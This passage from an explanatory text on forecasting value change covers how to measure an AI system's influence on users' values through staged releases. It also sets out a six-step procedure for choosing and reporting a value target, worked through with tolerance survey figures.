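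The 5% figure is probably too high, but nobody has measured the true figure over years of ordinary use. The chatbot experiments by Rahman, Teng and their colleagues found effects that lasted from a few minutes to two weeks, but they don't show whether thousands of small, similar nudges add up.

In a Lexis table, an AI system that influenced everyone's values equally would produce a period effect, mixed with every other influence of the same years. If young people used it more, its influence could look like a cohort effect. More survey rounds would not separate the system's influence from the others. A developer could instead release a new version to randomly chosen users first and compare changes in their values with changes in the values of users still waiting. That comparison becomes impossible once everyone has the new version, so the first measurements have to come before the release.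 The developer should also keep collecting judgements from people who rarely use AI, although they may differ from heavy users in other ways.

### A procedure for choosing and reporting a target

1. *Name the target.* State whose values the system should match, at what date and under what conditions. "Human values" is too vague to forecast, whereas "the average view of British adults in 2040" is not.
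2. *Name the slope it needs.* If the target requires only a + p or p + c, report that sum and leave the three effects mixed. If it requires a, p or c separately, say so before choosing a method.
3. *Say what will continue.* Give one forecast in which all trends continue and at least one in which the period trend stops. Describe a slowdown as a change from the present pace where possible, since that forecast does not depend on the separation.
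4. *Report the range.* Use stated assumptions to bound the missing slope, and show the sampling error as well. Keep forecasts for cohorts already surveyed apart from guesses about later ones.
5. *Defend the moral choice separately.* Explain why the system should follow present, forecast or reflective values, and which causes of change should count. The statistics cannot supply this argument.
6. *Prefer a decision that holds across the range.* If different slopes would lead to different decisions, choose one that is easy to reverse and set a date for measuring again.

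For the tolerance data, a report might read: "Between 1990 and 2020, tolerance rose by 0.5 points a year among people of the same age. If all trends continue and the mix of ages stays the same, the average will be 10 points higher in 2040. If the period trend stops, it will be between 0 and 6 points higher, assuming that ageing does not raise tolerance and that later cohorts are at least as tolerant as earlier ones."

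The average score in 2020 was 60.5, so these forecasts put the 2040 average at 70.5 if everything continues and between 60.5 and 66.5 if the period trend stops. If a developer would choose a more permissive default for any average above 60, all of these forecasts support that choice, and the developer wouldn't need to know the slopes. If the threshold were 65, the decision would depend on the unknown cohort slope. The developer could then keep the present default and survey people again every two years. At the trend's usual pace, the target would be at most one point out of date, although a sudden shift like Gallup's 7-point fall between 2022 and 2023 would call for an earlier survey.
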